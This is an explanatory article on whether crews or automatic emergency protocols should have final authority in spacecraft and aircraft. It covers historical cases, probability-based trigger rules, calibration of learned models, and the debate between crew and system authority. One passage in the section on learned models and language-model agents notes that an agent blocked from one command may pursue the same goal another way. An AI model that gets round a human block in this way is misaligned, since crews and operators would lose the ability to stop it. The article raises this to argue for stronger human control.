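# Human override of autonomous systems that follow emergency protocols

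## Emergency protocols and crew authority

Spacecraft, aircraft and industrial plants have automatic systems that respond to emergencies by following rules engineers wrote long beforehand. These systems can shut down a pump, abort a launch or pull an aircraft away from the ground. Crews and plant operators can often stop or overrule them, but not always and not in every way. How much power people should have over these systems has been in dispute since the first human spaceflight.

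### Vostok 1

When Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space on 12 April 1961, automatic equipment flew his capsule, Vostok 1. In an emergency, he could perform two functions manually: turning the craft to the right attitude for descent and firing the braking rocket. The designers had put a digital lock on the manual control for turning the craft. The historian Gerovitch, in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*, traces the lock to a worry that weightlessness might affect the pilot's judgement. Nine days before the flight, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, raised the matter, and the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had to give his personal assurances.

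The designers argued over whether to tell Gagarin the combination or radio it to him if he needed it, and settled on a sealed envelope in the cabin. According to *Red Star in Orbit*, the radio plan came from the space doctors and made little sense, because the radio seemed more likely to fail than the autopilot. Gerovitch disagrees about the doctors, writing that the leading physician wanted Gagarin to do more and that Korolev wanted him to touch nothing. Gerovitch's version is better grounded because it draws on a diary that an Air Force general kept in those weeks.

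Gagarin learned the secret code before launch. The Moscow Times (2011) reports that Oleg Ivanovsky, who headed the team that strapped Gagarin in, whispered the digits 1-2-5 to him and learned that his instructor had already done the same. According to Gerovitch, they did not want him to waste time on an envelope in a real emergency.

Gagarin never used the code. In the *Top Secret Report of Major Yuri Gagarin* (1961), he told a state commission the day after the flight that the automatic system had turned the craft correctly and fired the braking rocket for 40 seconds. The cabin should then have separated from the rest of the craft within 10 to 12 seconds, but it took about ten minutes, with everything spinning at some 30 degrees a second. Neither of his manual functions applied to this fault, which was not the kind of trouble the lock guarded against. Gagarin worked out that he would still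 come down somewhere in the Soviet Union, judged that this was no emergency, and signalled that all was normal.

The commission asked Gagarin whether he could have managed the descent by hand. According to the transcript, *Questions to Yu. A. Gagarin and Answers of Yu. A. Gagarin* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1961), he answered that he could have controlled the ship and landed it himself. But he had not tried, and he said in the same session that he could see neither the ground nor the horizon over the night side of the Earth, so his claim is most credible for a descent in daylight.

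The American capsule of the same period, Mercury, was also fully automatic, but Gerovitch counts 56 switches on its panel against 4 on Vostok's. Mercury astronauts could override the automatic equipment to separate from the booster, start the emergency rescue system and release the parachutes. The two programmes knew equally little about how people would behave in orbit, but they differed considerably on who could stop an automatic system and under what conditions. On Vostok, the pilot could do so only if the automatic equipment had failed and he was collected enough to enter three digits.

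### Protocols, overrides and final authority

An emergency protocol is a response, fixed in advance, that a system starts when set conditions hold. The crew are the people on board, or at the controls of a plant, who are responsible for the operation; ground controllers are a separate party. An override is any human action that takes precedence over what the automatic system is doing or about to do. It comes in three forms:

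- To inhibit a protocol is to stop it from starting. A plant operator who switches off a smoke-triggered shutdown before welding near the detector has inhibited it.
- To cancel a protocol is to stop it after it has started, as when a pilot ends an automatic climb away from the ground.
- In a manual takeover the crew operates the vehicle or plant itself. Pavel Beliaev did this in 1965 when he turned the spacecraft Voskhod 2 by hand.

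Final authority is the right to decide what happens when the crew's decision and the system's action conflict. A crew that can cancel a protocol still lacks final authority if the system can restart it a second later.

### The four outcomes

A protocol is right when it activates in a real emergency and its response helps. It is wrong when it activates without an emergency (a needless activation) or when its response makes matters worse. The crew either lets the protocol run or overrides it.

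| | Crew lets it run | Crew overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol is right | The response deals with the emergency | Costly error: the emergency goes unanswered |
| Protocol is wrong | Costly error: the response does the harm | The override prevents the harm |

The crew chooses the column, but it has to guess the row.

According to Gerovitch, the crew of Voskhod 2 were preparing for descent when an error in the automatic system's mathematical model caused it to register a fault in the engines that turn the craft and shut them down. Another rule then blocked the braking rocket because the craft was not pointing the right way. Each rule made sense on its own, but together they would have left the two men stranded in orbit. Ground control ordered the crew to turn the craft manually, which was the only option left.

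The takeover worked, but badly. To make room for other equipment, the designers had moved the optical sight and the hand controller to the left of the commander's seat, because they thought nobody was likely to need them. Beliaev had to lie across both seats to use them while his crewmate, Alexei Leonov, held him in place. Getting back into their seats delayed firing the rocket by 30 or 40 seconds. The capsule overshot its target, and they spent two nights in a snowbound forest.

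The error in the top row is a wrong cancellation, as when a crew blames an alarm on a faulty smoke detector and stops the extinguishing system during a real fire. Which error matters more depends on how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, so it varies by protocol.

### Why engineers fix the response in advance

The most obvious reason to let an autonomous system act without waiting for the crew is speed. Every emergency has a time budget, which is the time from its first sign to the last moment a response can start and still work. Sometimes that is less time than a person needs to notice the problem, understand it and act. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018) uses a closely related measure, "time to criticality", which is the time from the first sign of a problem until it critically affects operations if nobody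 intervenes. The time budget is shorter because the response itself takes time to work.

The crew may also be in no state to act. Gagarin was a fit young fighter pilot on a flight that was going well, but he reported that the instruments blurred and his sight began to go grey for two or three seconds at the peak of re-entry, when the force felt like more than ten times normal gravity.

Emergency protocols can also be better thought out than decisions made during an emergency. Engineers can spend months studying a failure, testing the response and arguing about it, while a crew has minutes and a panel full of alarms. Gagarin made a similar point about his checklist, which he thought necessary because a pilot busy with recordings and reports should not be trying to remember things as well. Konstantin Feoktistov, one of Vostok's leading designers, went further and told the cosmonauts that automatic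 systems would in principle do all the work, to rule out human error. Gerovitch gives good reason to doubt that human error fully explains this reliance on automation, since Soviet designers admitted that their equipment was so unreliable that only duplicate sets brought the risk down to an acceptable level.

### Why crews get authority over it

An emergency protocol covers only the situations its writers anticipated, and a fixed response can't be revised as an emergency unfolds. During the Apollo 13 emergency of 1970, controllers believed that a fuel cell in the main spacecraft had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data, but the normal data transfer alone took around 20 minutes. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) describes how controllers rewrote the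 procedure while reading it out to the crew, who repeated each step back and asked questions.

An emergency protocol acts on the data its sensors and software supply, even when that data is wrong. Adding identical computers protects against a broken part but not against an error that all the copies share. According to NASA's account of its rules for crewed vehicles, this concern led engineers to add a fifth computer to the Space Shuttle's original four. It had independently written software for ascent and re-entry, and the crew could select it.

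Finally, a rule may protect one system while endangering others that it does not take into account. In 2013 a pump on the International Space Station shut itself down because the fluid in its cooling loop was too cold. The station's other loop could not fully replace it, so critical systems were in danger of overheating. A flight controller on the ground began restarting the pump at once. Half an hour later the loop was still colder than it should have been, which means that the protocol had responded to a real fault. The repair took 12 days of round-the-clock work and a spacewalk. The controllers still had good reason to reverse the shutdown. The four-outcome table does not cover this case, and real disputes between people and automatic systems often resemble it more than they resemble a false alarm.

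NASA's own rules have long leaned towards the crew: a 1998 requirement had crews able to take manual control in every phase of flight.

### Scripted rules, learned models and language-model agents

All the automatic systems described so far followed rules that engineers had written, and most systems in service still do. With scripted rules, the same inputs give the same response, and anyone with access to the script can look up what triggers each response. *Artificial Intelligence* (Frank, 2019), a survey of NASA's work on automation for crewed missions, describes two languages for writing such rules. Timeliner, which runs on the space station, reads enough like English that people with little programming experience can follow it. In one demonstration, a Timeliner script powered up an experiment rack after a single operator action. It issued 59 commands, monitored 236 items of data and covered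 the duties of three flight controllers. The other language, PLEXIL, allows loops and branches for contingencies but remains deterministic, so engineers can formally check what a plan will do.

A learned model gets its behaviour from training data. Engineers choose the data and the goal, but they do not write the condition that triggers the model, and a crew cannot look it up. Such a model might detect a failing pump before any fixed temperature limit would, but it might also react to a harmless pattern that was missing from its training data. The response can still be scripted, with a learned detector triggering a fixed sequence. The crew then knows what the sequence will do, but has to judge whether the detector is right to decide whether to cancel.

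A language-model agent uses a model trained on large amounts of text to turn a goal stated in words into a plan, then issues commands through other software. Because it composes its response on the spot, an agent acting freely is not following an emergency protocol, though it could start one or work within limits fixed by engineers. Blocking one command usually stops a script, but an agent may try another way to reach the same goal, so the crew would need a way to stop the agent itself. Frank's survey covers symbolic reasoning and machine learning but not language-model agents, and the flights described above are evidence only about scripted rules.

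### Communication delay

On the space station, the crew is often not the first to deal with an emergency. Parisi and colleagues report that more than 80 experts are watching from the ground at any moment, and during the 2013 pump failure controllers told the astronauts to carry on with their normal work. This support depends on radio signals arriving almost instantly, but at Mars the one-way delay will be up to 22 minutes (NASA, 2023). NASA's *2025 Architecture Concept Review* (2025) describes communication delays and blackouts as unavoidable on crewed Mars missions, although good design can reduce the blackouts.

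The effect on authority is a matter of arithmetic. Ground controllers can make a decision only if

time budget > signal to Earth + time to decide + signal back + time to act.

When Mars is farthest from Earth, a message to Earth and the reply take at least 40 minutes in total to travel. Experts on Earth therefore cannot respond in time to an emergency that must be handled sooner.

Parisi and colleagues examined real anomalies from Apollo and the space station and asked at what round-trip communication delay ground support would have failed. At about 3 seconds, the delay during Apollo, the crew already has to do the piloting. At 5 to 10 seconds, controllers start to lose the ability to correct a crew at work. On Apollo 16, the ground noticed loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness in time to warn his partner, but with a delay of that length the warning might have come too late. Planned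 lunar missions face delays of 5 to 14 seconds because NASA's radio network adds its own delays. At one to five minutes, the crew probably has to make some urgent decisions alone, and at around ten minutes it has to handle nearly everything urgent. Parisi and colleagues call these thresholds notional because no crew has flown with a delay much beyond 3 seconds.

They also considered how the 2013 pump failure would unfold on the way to Mars, with a crew of four and a 20-minute communication delay each way. The crew would face about 30 alarms. Two crew members would restart the pump, one carrying out the procedure and the other checking, while the other two decided which systems to switch off. Controllers on Earth would not risk sending commands to a vehicle whose current state they did not know. Their first reply would reach the crew at least 40 minutes after the first alarm. In 2013, by about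 minute 30, controllers had already restarted the loop and seen that it was still too cold.

Four people cannot do the work of 80, so the onboard system has to do part of it. Frank describes simulated missions with communication delays of up to 300 seconds, in which workload generally rose with the delay for both crew and controllers, and planning and fault-finding software reduced it. In a seven-month trial on the station, astronauts used such software to manage a water analyser and a set of laptops without the usual help from the ground. They and the software handled the analyser correctly 88% of the time. That rate is encouraging for routine work but far too low for an emergency, which the trial was not designed to test. Badger and colleagues consider a harder case, an empty spacecraft orbiting Mars while its crew is on the surface. The onboard system has to respond alone, and they recommend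 designing the hardware so that faults take longer to become critical.

There is still little research on this. Karasinski (2025) reviewed the field for NASA and coded 52 experiments. Only 15 were both relevant to spaceflight and focused on the effects of delay, and only four of those tested a remedy.

A crew far from Earth also can't rely on ground control to decide whether to override an automatic system. In 1965, ground control decided, after some deliberation, to set aside the automatic system on Voskhod 2 and have the crew turn the craft by hand. A crew facing the same failure near Mars would have to work out for itself that the engines were sound and the software was wrong.

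## How an emergency protocol decides to act

A crew that suspects a protocol is wrong needs some idea of how it came to act. In a scripted system, seven steps lead from the sensor reading to the response, and each can fail in a different way. This section uses the example of a spacecraft protocol that cancels an engine burn if the cabin seems to be losing air.

### From sensor reading to response

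An emergency protocol starts with a sensor reading, and sensors often measure something related to the emergency rather than the emergency itself. A leak alarm can use cabin pressure and how fast it is falling, but pressure in a sealed cabin also falls when the air cools, in proportion to the absolute temperature. During Artemis II, NASA's flight of four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, the cabin of the Orion capsule cooled by about 10°F with the shell heaters off, according to Briefly's *As Artemis II zooms to the Moon*. That much cooling would lower the pressure in a sealed cabin by nearly 2% without any air escaping.

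Sensors also break. A sensor stuck at its last normal reading is harder to notice than one that spikes or drifts, because it still shows normal conditions during a real leak.

The software checks whether each sensor reading is valid. It rejects values that are physically impossible, change faster than the measured quantity can, or have stayed identical for suspiciously long. A wrong value that looks plausible still passes. Worse, the check can reject a correct value. If engineers assumed that cabin pressure never falls faster than a certain rate, the software will treat the pressure drop from a large hole as a sensor fault.

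If the spacecraft has several sensors for the same quantity, the protocol next combines their results by voting. The table shows how different voting rules perform with three hypothetical sensors. Each sensor detects 99% of leaks and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of cases without a leak, and the sensors fail independently.

| Sensors that must agree | False alarms per million occasions without a leak | Missed leaks per million leaks |
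|---|---|---|
| One sensor, no voting | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Any one of three | 14,925 | 1 |
| Two of three | 75 | 298 |
| All three | about 0.1 | 29,701 |

A protocol that acts when two out of three sensors detect an emergency is less likely to raise a false alarm or miss a real emergency than one that relies on a single sensor, provided the sensors fail independently. If ice blocks a tube that feeds two of them, the two wrong readings outvote the correct one.

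The protocol then compares the agreed value with a threshold, and usually waits to see whether the value stays past it for a set persistence time. Suppose readings arrive once a second and random noise pushes 1 in 100 of them over the limit. A protocol that acts on any single reading will act needlessly about every 100 seconds. If it waits for three in a row, it will act needlessly about once every 12 days, but the wait uses two seconds of the time budget. This only works against noise that changes from one reading to the next. A fan that lowers the pressure at the sensor for a full minute would still trigger the protocol.

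Crossing the threshold shows that a reading is abnormal but not what caused it. Simple protocols respond without diagnosing the cause. Others attempt a diagnosis, typically by matching the pattern of readings against a list of faults that engineers drew up. If the actual fault isn't on the list, the protocol may misidentify it as the listed fault it most resembles.

Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a poor response. The space station pump that shut itself down in 2013 really was too cold, but the shutdown put other systems at risk. A protocol may also have very few responses available. In a rehearsal for the Artemis II launch in early February 2026, the software running the last part of the countdown automatically stopped the clock with about five minutes left because of a spike in the liquid hydrogen leak rate (collectSPACE, 2026). Engineers dealt with a leak during the same test more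 gradually, by stopping the hydrogen flow, letting the connection warm up so that the seals could settle back into place, and adjusting the flow.

The last step is execution. A valve may jam or a command may never arrive, so a well-designed script checks that the response has had its intended effect. The response can disturb the readings that triggered it, as when switching off a fan changes the airflow past a pressure sensor. It can also come too late, because every earlier step has used some of the available time.

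### The trigger rule

Where should the threshold be? The answer depends on how likely the emergency is and on how bad each mistake would be.

Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, given all the evidence so far. Count the harm from a needless activation as 1 and the harm from continuing through a real emergency as *C*. Acting in a real emergency and continuing when nothing is wrong both count as 0. The expected costs are then:

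- acting: (1 − *p*) × 1
- continuing: *p* × *C*

Acting is cheaper when *pC* > 1 − *p*. Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(1 + *C*) > 1, so the rule is:

act if *p* > 1/(1 + *C*)

If acting needlessly and continuing through an emergency are equally bad, the protocol should act once an emergency is more likely than not. If continuing through an emergency is 100 times worse, it should act once the probability of an emergency reaches 1/101, or just under 1%. Near that threshold, about 99 of every 100 activations will be needless even when the protocol is working as it should. Many false alarms therefore don't prove that a protocol is badly designed.

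The rule assumes that the response works. If it prevents the harm only half the time, acting avoids half of *C* on average, and the threshold for *C* = 100 roughly doubles, to 1/51. The threshold is higher still if the response brings dangers of its own.

Scripted protocols generally don't calculate *p* in flight. Engineers do this calculation, or make a rougher judgement, when they choose the limits. The crew might not accept the engineers' value of *C*, in which case they can disagree with the system's response even when their assessment of the emergency matches the system's.

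### An invented leak alarm

The numbers in this example are invented. A spacecraft is about to fire its engine to leave Earth orbit. Before any alarm, the probability of a cabin leak (the "prior") is 0.001. The leak sensor detects 99% of leaks and raises a false alarm 0.5% of the time when there is no leak. Flying on with a leak would be 100 times as bad as calling off the burn unnecessarily.

Imagine a million such burns. In 1,000 of them there is a leak, and the sensor catches 990. In the other 999,000 it raises 4,995 false alarms. An alarm therefore means a real leak in 990 cases out of 5,985:

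*p* = 990 / (990 + 4,995) ≈ 0.165

The probability that the emergency is real is about 17%, so the alarm is probably false. The protocol should still abort, because 17% is far above the 1% threshold. The expected loss is 16.5 if it continues and 0.83 if it aborts.

A second, independent sensor of the same quality would read normal in only 1% of the 990 real leaks, or about 10 cases, but in 99.5% of the 4,995 false alarms, or about 4,970. If it reads normal, the probability of a leak falls to about 10 in 4,980, or 0.2%. That is well under the threshold, so the right choice is to continue.

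A crew that overrides an abort after looking at a second gauge may therefore be making good use of evidence the protocol lacked. But the crew also needs to be right about *C*, because if *C* is above about 500, the remaining 0.2% justifies aborting.

The second reading is worth waiting for if there is time. The average loss is 0.83 if the protocol aborts on the first alarm, and about 0.17 if it checks the second sensor and then follows the rule. Most of that 0.17 comes from the rare leak that the second sensor misses. If the second reading would arrive after the time budget runs out, the protocol has to abort on the first alarm.

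Whether the sensors' false alarms are independent matters more when the sensors agree than when they disagree. If false alarms are independent and both sensors raise the alarm, the probability of a leak is 97.5%. If one false alarm in five instead comes from something that sets off both sensors together, such as a change in airflow, the probability falls to 49%, which is still high enough to justify an abort. With one alarm and one normal reading, the same shared cause raises the probability only from 0.20% to 0.25%.

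The prior probability of an emergency deserves as much attention as the sensor readings. In 1997 a Progress cargo ship struck the Russian space station Mir and made a hole that let air escape (Daily Planet DC, 2026). After a collision, a crew should start with a higher estimate of the chance of a leak than one in a thousand. If they put it at 50% before looking at any instrument, one alarm and one normal reading would bring it to 67%. A fixed pressure limit doesn't account for the collision unless engineers designed it to.

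### The Artemis II leak warning

The crew of Artemis II faced a real decision of this kind on 2 April 2026, the day after launch, before the translunar injection burn, the engine firing that would take them out of Earth orbit and towards the Moon. Smithsonian Magazine's *It’s Almost ‘All Systems Go’ for Artemis 2* calls this the most critical decision after the launch, because the burn commits the crew to a nine-day journey.

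NASA's mission management team almost certainly approved the burn before the warning occurred. The team polled "go" for a burn at 7:49 p.m. Eastern time, and the lead flight director, Jeff Radigan, radioed the news to the crew, according to CBS News' *Artemis II crew clears Earth orbit, heads for the moon* (2026). When NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026) announced the poll, the astronauts had yet to do their first exercise sessions, and the warning came after an exercise period.

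About 15 minutes before the burn that would send Artemis II to the Moon, an indicator warned of a cabin leak. Astronomy's *NASA Artemis 2 astronauts leave Earth for the Moon* (2026) quotes the Canadian astronaut Jeremy Hansen, who remembered it as 20 minutes. The crew began to think about calling off the burn, getting into their spacesuits and finding a way home "in a day or less". Hansen and the commander, Reid Wiseman, had rehearsed for this, and a photograph in the Canadian Space Agency's *Artemis II astronauts simulate cabin leak* shows them with checklists in a mock-up of the capsule in June 2025.

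Controllers in Houston found both cabin pressure and temperature stable, as Michigan Public's *NASA's Artemis II has left Earth's orbit* (2026) reports. Checking both was sensible because a warming cabin can hide a slow loss of air. Hansen said the crew could also see on board that the pressure was good, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Okaz puts the warning after the burn, but the American accounts and Hansen's own description contradict this. Aviation Week's *Artemis II Crew Conducts Translunar Injection Maneuver* (2026) reports that an air recirculation operation after the exercise period caused the warning. The engine fired on time, and Judd Frieling, one of the flight directors, later called the warning "a false indication".

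The software's role ended with a warning, and people diagnosed the problem and chose the response. It is less clear who made the choice. According to Smithsonian Magazine's account of a simulation of the same burn, the flight director decides whether to continue or abort, and nothing happens in the control room without that person's approval. Most likely, the earlier "go" stood because the flight director saw no reason to withdraw it. The crew contributed an observation that agreed with Houston's.

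That agreement was weaker evidence than it sounds if the crew's display and the controllers' screens used the same pressure sensors. The known cause of the alarm may have been stronger evidence. In the invented example, if running the air recirculation sets off the leak sensor half the time, an alarm during recirculation raises the probability of a leak only to 0.2%, the same level to which a normal reading from a second sensor would lower it.

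Checking the sensors took time, and the crew had only just enough. *'Cabin leak suspected'* (Dobrijevic, 2026) reports that Victor Glover, the pilot, has since said the same warning five minutes later could have changed everything. With ten minutes to go instead of fifteen, the sensors would still have shown a healthy cabin, but the people checking them might have run out of time and called off a trip to the Moon unnecessarily.

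Besides the leak warning, several onboard systems produced unexpected alerts, including one in the middle of the crew's sleep period that pointed to a serious fuel problem, according to *Scare on the Moon*. Officials told reporters that one purpose of the flight was to learn how to set up the capsule so that false alarms would not distract the crew. Briefly reports that Howard Hu, who manages the Orion programme, attributed false alarms from the environmental sensors to conservative limits and expected to adjust the limits for Artemis III.

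Looser limits reduce false alarms but can also miss more real emergencies. Suppose a looser limit on the invented leak sensor halves the false alarms to 0.25% but lowers detection from 99% to 95%. If the protocol aborts on every alarm, the average loss per burn at *C* = 100 rises by a quarter, because the extra missed leaks outweigh the unnecessary aborts avoided. At *C* = 10, it falls by about 40%. Aircraft designers face the same trade-off with systems that steer an aircraft away from the ground, where too cautious a limit interferes with intentional low flying. A count of false alarms therefore can't show whether Orion's limits were too tight, because that also depends on what looser limits would have missed.

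### What changes with a learned model

The rules described so far are all scripted. A learned model could take over any part of the chain, but it fits most naturally in the middle, where it would replace the fixed threshold and the list of faults while the response stayed scripted. Its advantage there is that a model trained on data from enough ordinary days on board might learn that pressure readings shift when the crew has been exercising and the fans are running, and not raise an alarm.

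When inputs are unlike its training data, a learned model still produces an answer and may assign it high confidence, but its training gives no good reason to trust that answer. Artemis II, for example, was the first flight of Orion with people on board. A leak detector built before that flight could have been trained on data from simulations, ground tests and uncrewed flight, but not from four astronauts taking turns to exercise in the cabin in space.

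Engineers can put a filter in front of the model that checks whether each input lies within the range of the training data and returns control to the scripted limits if any input doesn't. The filter will miss new combinations of familiar values, though. Pressure, temperature and fan speed can each be ordinary while their combination is absent from the training data. Older safeguards such as voting and persistence times also help less. Three copies of one model vote the same way on the same input, and if a strange input lasts for a minute, the model will probably be wrong for the whole minute, however long the persistence time.

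A separate problem is that the trigger rule needs the probability of an emergency, not just a yes-or-no judgment. A model is calibrated if situations it gives a 2% chance of being emergencies turn out to be emergencies 2% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a model gives a 0.5% chance to situations that are emergencies 2% of the time. The protocol will continue when it should act, even though the model's estimate is off by only 1.5 percentage points.

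Such errors can come from the training data. Real leaks are rare, so developers may well train a leak detector on simulated data in which half the cases are leaks. If nobody corrects for this, the model will start from a 50% chance of a leak on every flight, before any sensor reading. In the invented example, its estimate after the alarm will be 99.5% instead of 17%. After the alarm and the normal second reading, its estimate will be 67% instead of 0.2%, and the protocol will abort a healthy flight.

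Engineers can correct this mistake with a line of algebra if they know the true prior. Checking the result is harder, because they need several hundred comparable cases with known outcomes to tell whether events the model rates at 0.5% happen 0.5% of the time or 2% of the time. Crewed spaceflight does not produce that many suspected leaks. Simulations can, but then the check depends on the simulator's accuracy.

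A language-model agent could take over both diagnosis and the choice of response. It might connect an alarm with an operation that appears only in the activity log, as the controllers did on Artemis II. But the probabilities it states may not be calibrated, and it may give different answers to the same input. It would be safer for the agent to gather evidence for the crew and for a scripted rule to control the abort.

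### AI on board in late 2026

Most of the learned models that have flown so far do jobs in which a mistake does little harm. The European Space Agency's small satellite Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, carried a neural network that discarded cloudy pictures to save transmission time, so a false positive meant losing a usable picture.

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove on Mars along routes that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, had planned on Earth. Engineers tested the commands in simulation before sending them. The rover had no passengers, the planning was not urgent, and people could reject the plan before the rover moved. An emergency protocol on a crewed ship might have none of these advantages.

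*AI is not ready to fly solo in space* (Tremper, July 2026) concluded that AI was not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknowns of a voyage and keep human travellers safe. That judgement may soon be out of date, because the models are improving quickly. But greater intelligence alone would not solve the calibration problem, because even a very capable model needs evidence about how often rare faults happen on a particular spacecraft.

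AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, plans to launch an uncrewed mission called Autonomy-1 in 2027 that would do everything after separating from its rocket without any command from the ground, according to *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026). Such a mission doesn't need a learned model, since scripts can also run without instructions from Earth. But it would have no ground controller to look at the pressure and temperature and decide that an alarm is false.

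The trigger threshold also changes when nobody is on board. If losing the spacecraft would be only five times as bad as a needless abort, the threshold rises from 1% to 16.7%. The invented sensor alarm, at 16.5%, would then fall just below the threshold and no longer stop the burn.

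## When the crew and when the system should prevail

Designers have to decide in advance whether the crew or the system prevails when the crew disagrees with an emergency response that has already started. Some engineers hold that the crew should always have final authority. Others would give the system authority whenever people cannot respond in time, or let authority shift between the two as the situation changes.

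### The case for the crew

The classic defence of crew authority comes from NASA researcher Charles Billings. His former assistant Dekker describes him in *Human-centred automation for ATM* as one of the main people behind the confidential US Aviation Safety Reporting System.

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. US regulations accordingly give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority. Billings held that to be in command, pilots need an active role in the operation and the information to carry it out. They must also be able to monitor the automatic systems, which is possible only if those systems normally behave predictably. By this standard, a crew that can cancel an automatic action but doesn't know what the system is doing is not in command. Billings also thought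 pilots were fallible and wanted automatic systems to monitor them in return.

Billings also argued that people can cope with failures nobody foresaw, because they can reason under uncertainty and use analogies when experience runs out. Two such failures happened to United Airlines in 1989, when a DC-10 had a catastrophic engine failure at Sioux City and a cargo door failed on a 747. He added that computers could reason this way only in narrow, well-understood domains. That is out of date for the best AI models of 2026, but it still applies to scripted protocols, which can't respond to a failure that nobody wrote a rule for.

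The argument from responsibility is still made today, as in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, where Pritchett insists that people who supervise automation cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. But the argument ties authority to responsibility without settling who should have both. A manufacturer could take responsibility for the few seconds in which its system prevails. Pritchett also points out that people are poor monitors, and that most autonomous systems cannot detect when they are reaching their limits and alert someone. A supervisor who has to watch for hours and then step in at once may be unable to use their authority in practice.

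The argument from unforeseen failures is stronger. On Voskhod 2, each automatic rule worked as written, and the two men got home because they could override the rules and had time to do so. Billings accepted that automation must take over tasks too urgent for people to perform effectively. His principle is therefore weakest for these tasks, which are also where emergency protocols are most useful.

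### The case for the system

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, have made the opposite case with probabilities. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a car whose computer detects that the vehicle ahead is braking hard while the driver does nothing. The computer can warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. Let *s* be the chance that it recognises the danger, *d* the chance that it recognises that the driver is not braking, and *r* the chance that a warned driver brakes in time. If the computer's two kinds of error are independent, the chance of preventing a crash is:

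- with automatic braking: *s* × *d*
- with a warning: *s* × *d* × *r*

With hypothetical values of 95% for *s*, 98% for *d* and 70% for *r*, automatic braking prevents 93% of the crashes and a warning prevents 65%.

Automatic braking can never do worse on this measure, because *r* cannot exceed 1. Both designs react to a clear road equally often, but Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that needless braking is worse than a needless warning because the car behind may hit this one. Their model includes the probability of needless reactions but not the harm they cause. It therefore shows that automatic braking prevents more crashes, but not that it does less harm overall.

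A computer that acts by itself can also wait longer than one that warns the driver, because it does not have to leave time for the driver to react. It can use that time to collect more evidence, which should mean fewer needless activations.

A driver may start to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. To prevent a collision, the computer would have to stop the driver from completing the lane change. "Hard protection" ignores the steering input for a while. "Soft protection" makes the wheel stiffer, but a determined driver can still turn it. Hard protection prevents the most collisions, but it also blocks safe lane changes when the computer is wrong.

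Inagaki and two colleagues tested automatic braking and hard protection, which blocks a driver's action, in a driving simulator with a computer that made no mistakes. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They were less willing to accept hard protection, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do but dislike one that stops them from doing what they want. That dislike is sensible on a real road, where the computer makes mistakes. An abort that starts by itself resembles automatic braking, and one that the crew cannot cancel resembles hard protection.

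*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) presents two more arguments for the system. One comes from the engineer William Rouse, who observed that people who most need help have the least attention to spare to ask for it. If they had the capacity to instruct and supervise an aid, they could probably do the task without one. An overloaded crew is therefore poorly able to decide when the system should take over.

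A system can sometimes carry out the crew's intention better than the crew's own commands do. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a warning that they were about to hit the ground. They applied full thrust but left the speed brakes extended from their earlier descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically could have prevented this. It is hard to think of a reason to want full thrust and speed brakes together, so such a mechanism would hardly ever act against the pilots' wishes.

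Inagaki and Sheridan also challenge the argument from responsibility. They doubt that it is wise to blame a person for an accident merely because the rules gave them full authority, if that person had only an instant to respond.

### Authority that moves with the situation

The clearest argument for a mixed arrangement comes from engine failure alerts during the takeoff run. The correct response depends on a speed called V1, which engineers calculate from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise take off and return for an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and, if stopping, pull back the throttles.

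Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. In the model the sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can also misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, or can hesitate without reaching any conclusion. Wrong and late decisions have costs that vary with the circumstances. Comparing the expected losses after an alert, he derived three results:

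- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate.
- In between, the answer depends on the situation.

Far below V1, the pilot has runway to spare, so a moment's hesitation does little harm and the pilot may recognise a false alert. Close to V1, a pilot who hesitates for a second before braking may run off the end of the runway. Inagaki concluded in the original 2000 paper that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

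Inagaki and two colleagues found in experiments that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as moving authority between pilot and computer did. A better display might still help pilots decide faster. The alert reads "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies. Inagaki had earlier recommended displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead.

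Sheridan and William Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, devised in 1978, also includes intermediate arrangements. At level 5 the computer carries out an action if a person approves it. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. Inagaki treats level 5 as the highest at which people keep final authority. He also reports a simulation that compared these three levels in the emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the steps and level 7 the lowest mental workload, so the best level depended on what the designers wanted to minimise.

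Shifting authority between the crew and the system can itself be dangerous. In an experiment that switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, very short cycles disrupted performance. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, concluded in a review of adaptive automation that badly managed transitions can be catastrophic.

The 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya is an extreme example of a transfer of authority that never took place. The pilot had accidentally commanded the autopilot to break off the approach and climb. He then decided to land, but did not follow the right procedure to cancel the climb. Inagaki describes how the pilot pushed down while the autopilot treated his push as a disturbance and countered it, each with growing force. A transfer of authority therefore has to be unmistakable to the crew. Even a carefully timed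 transfer can do harm if the people involved do not know when it happens.

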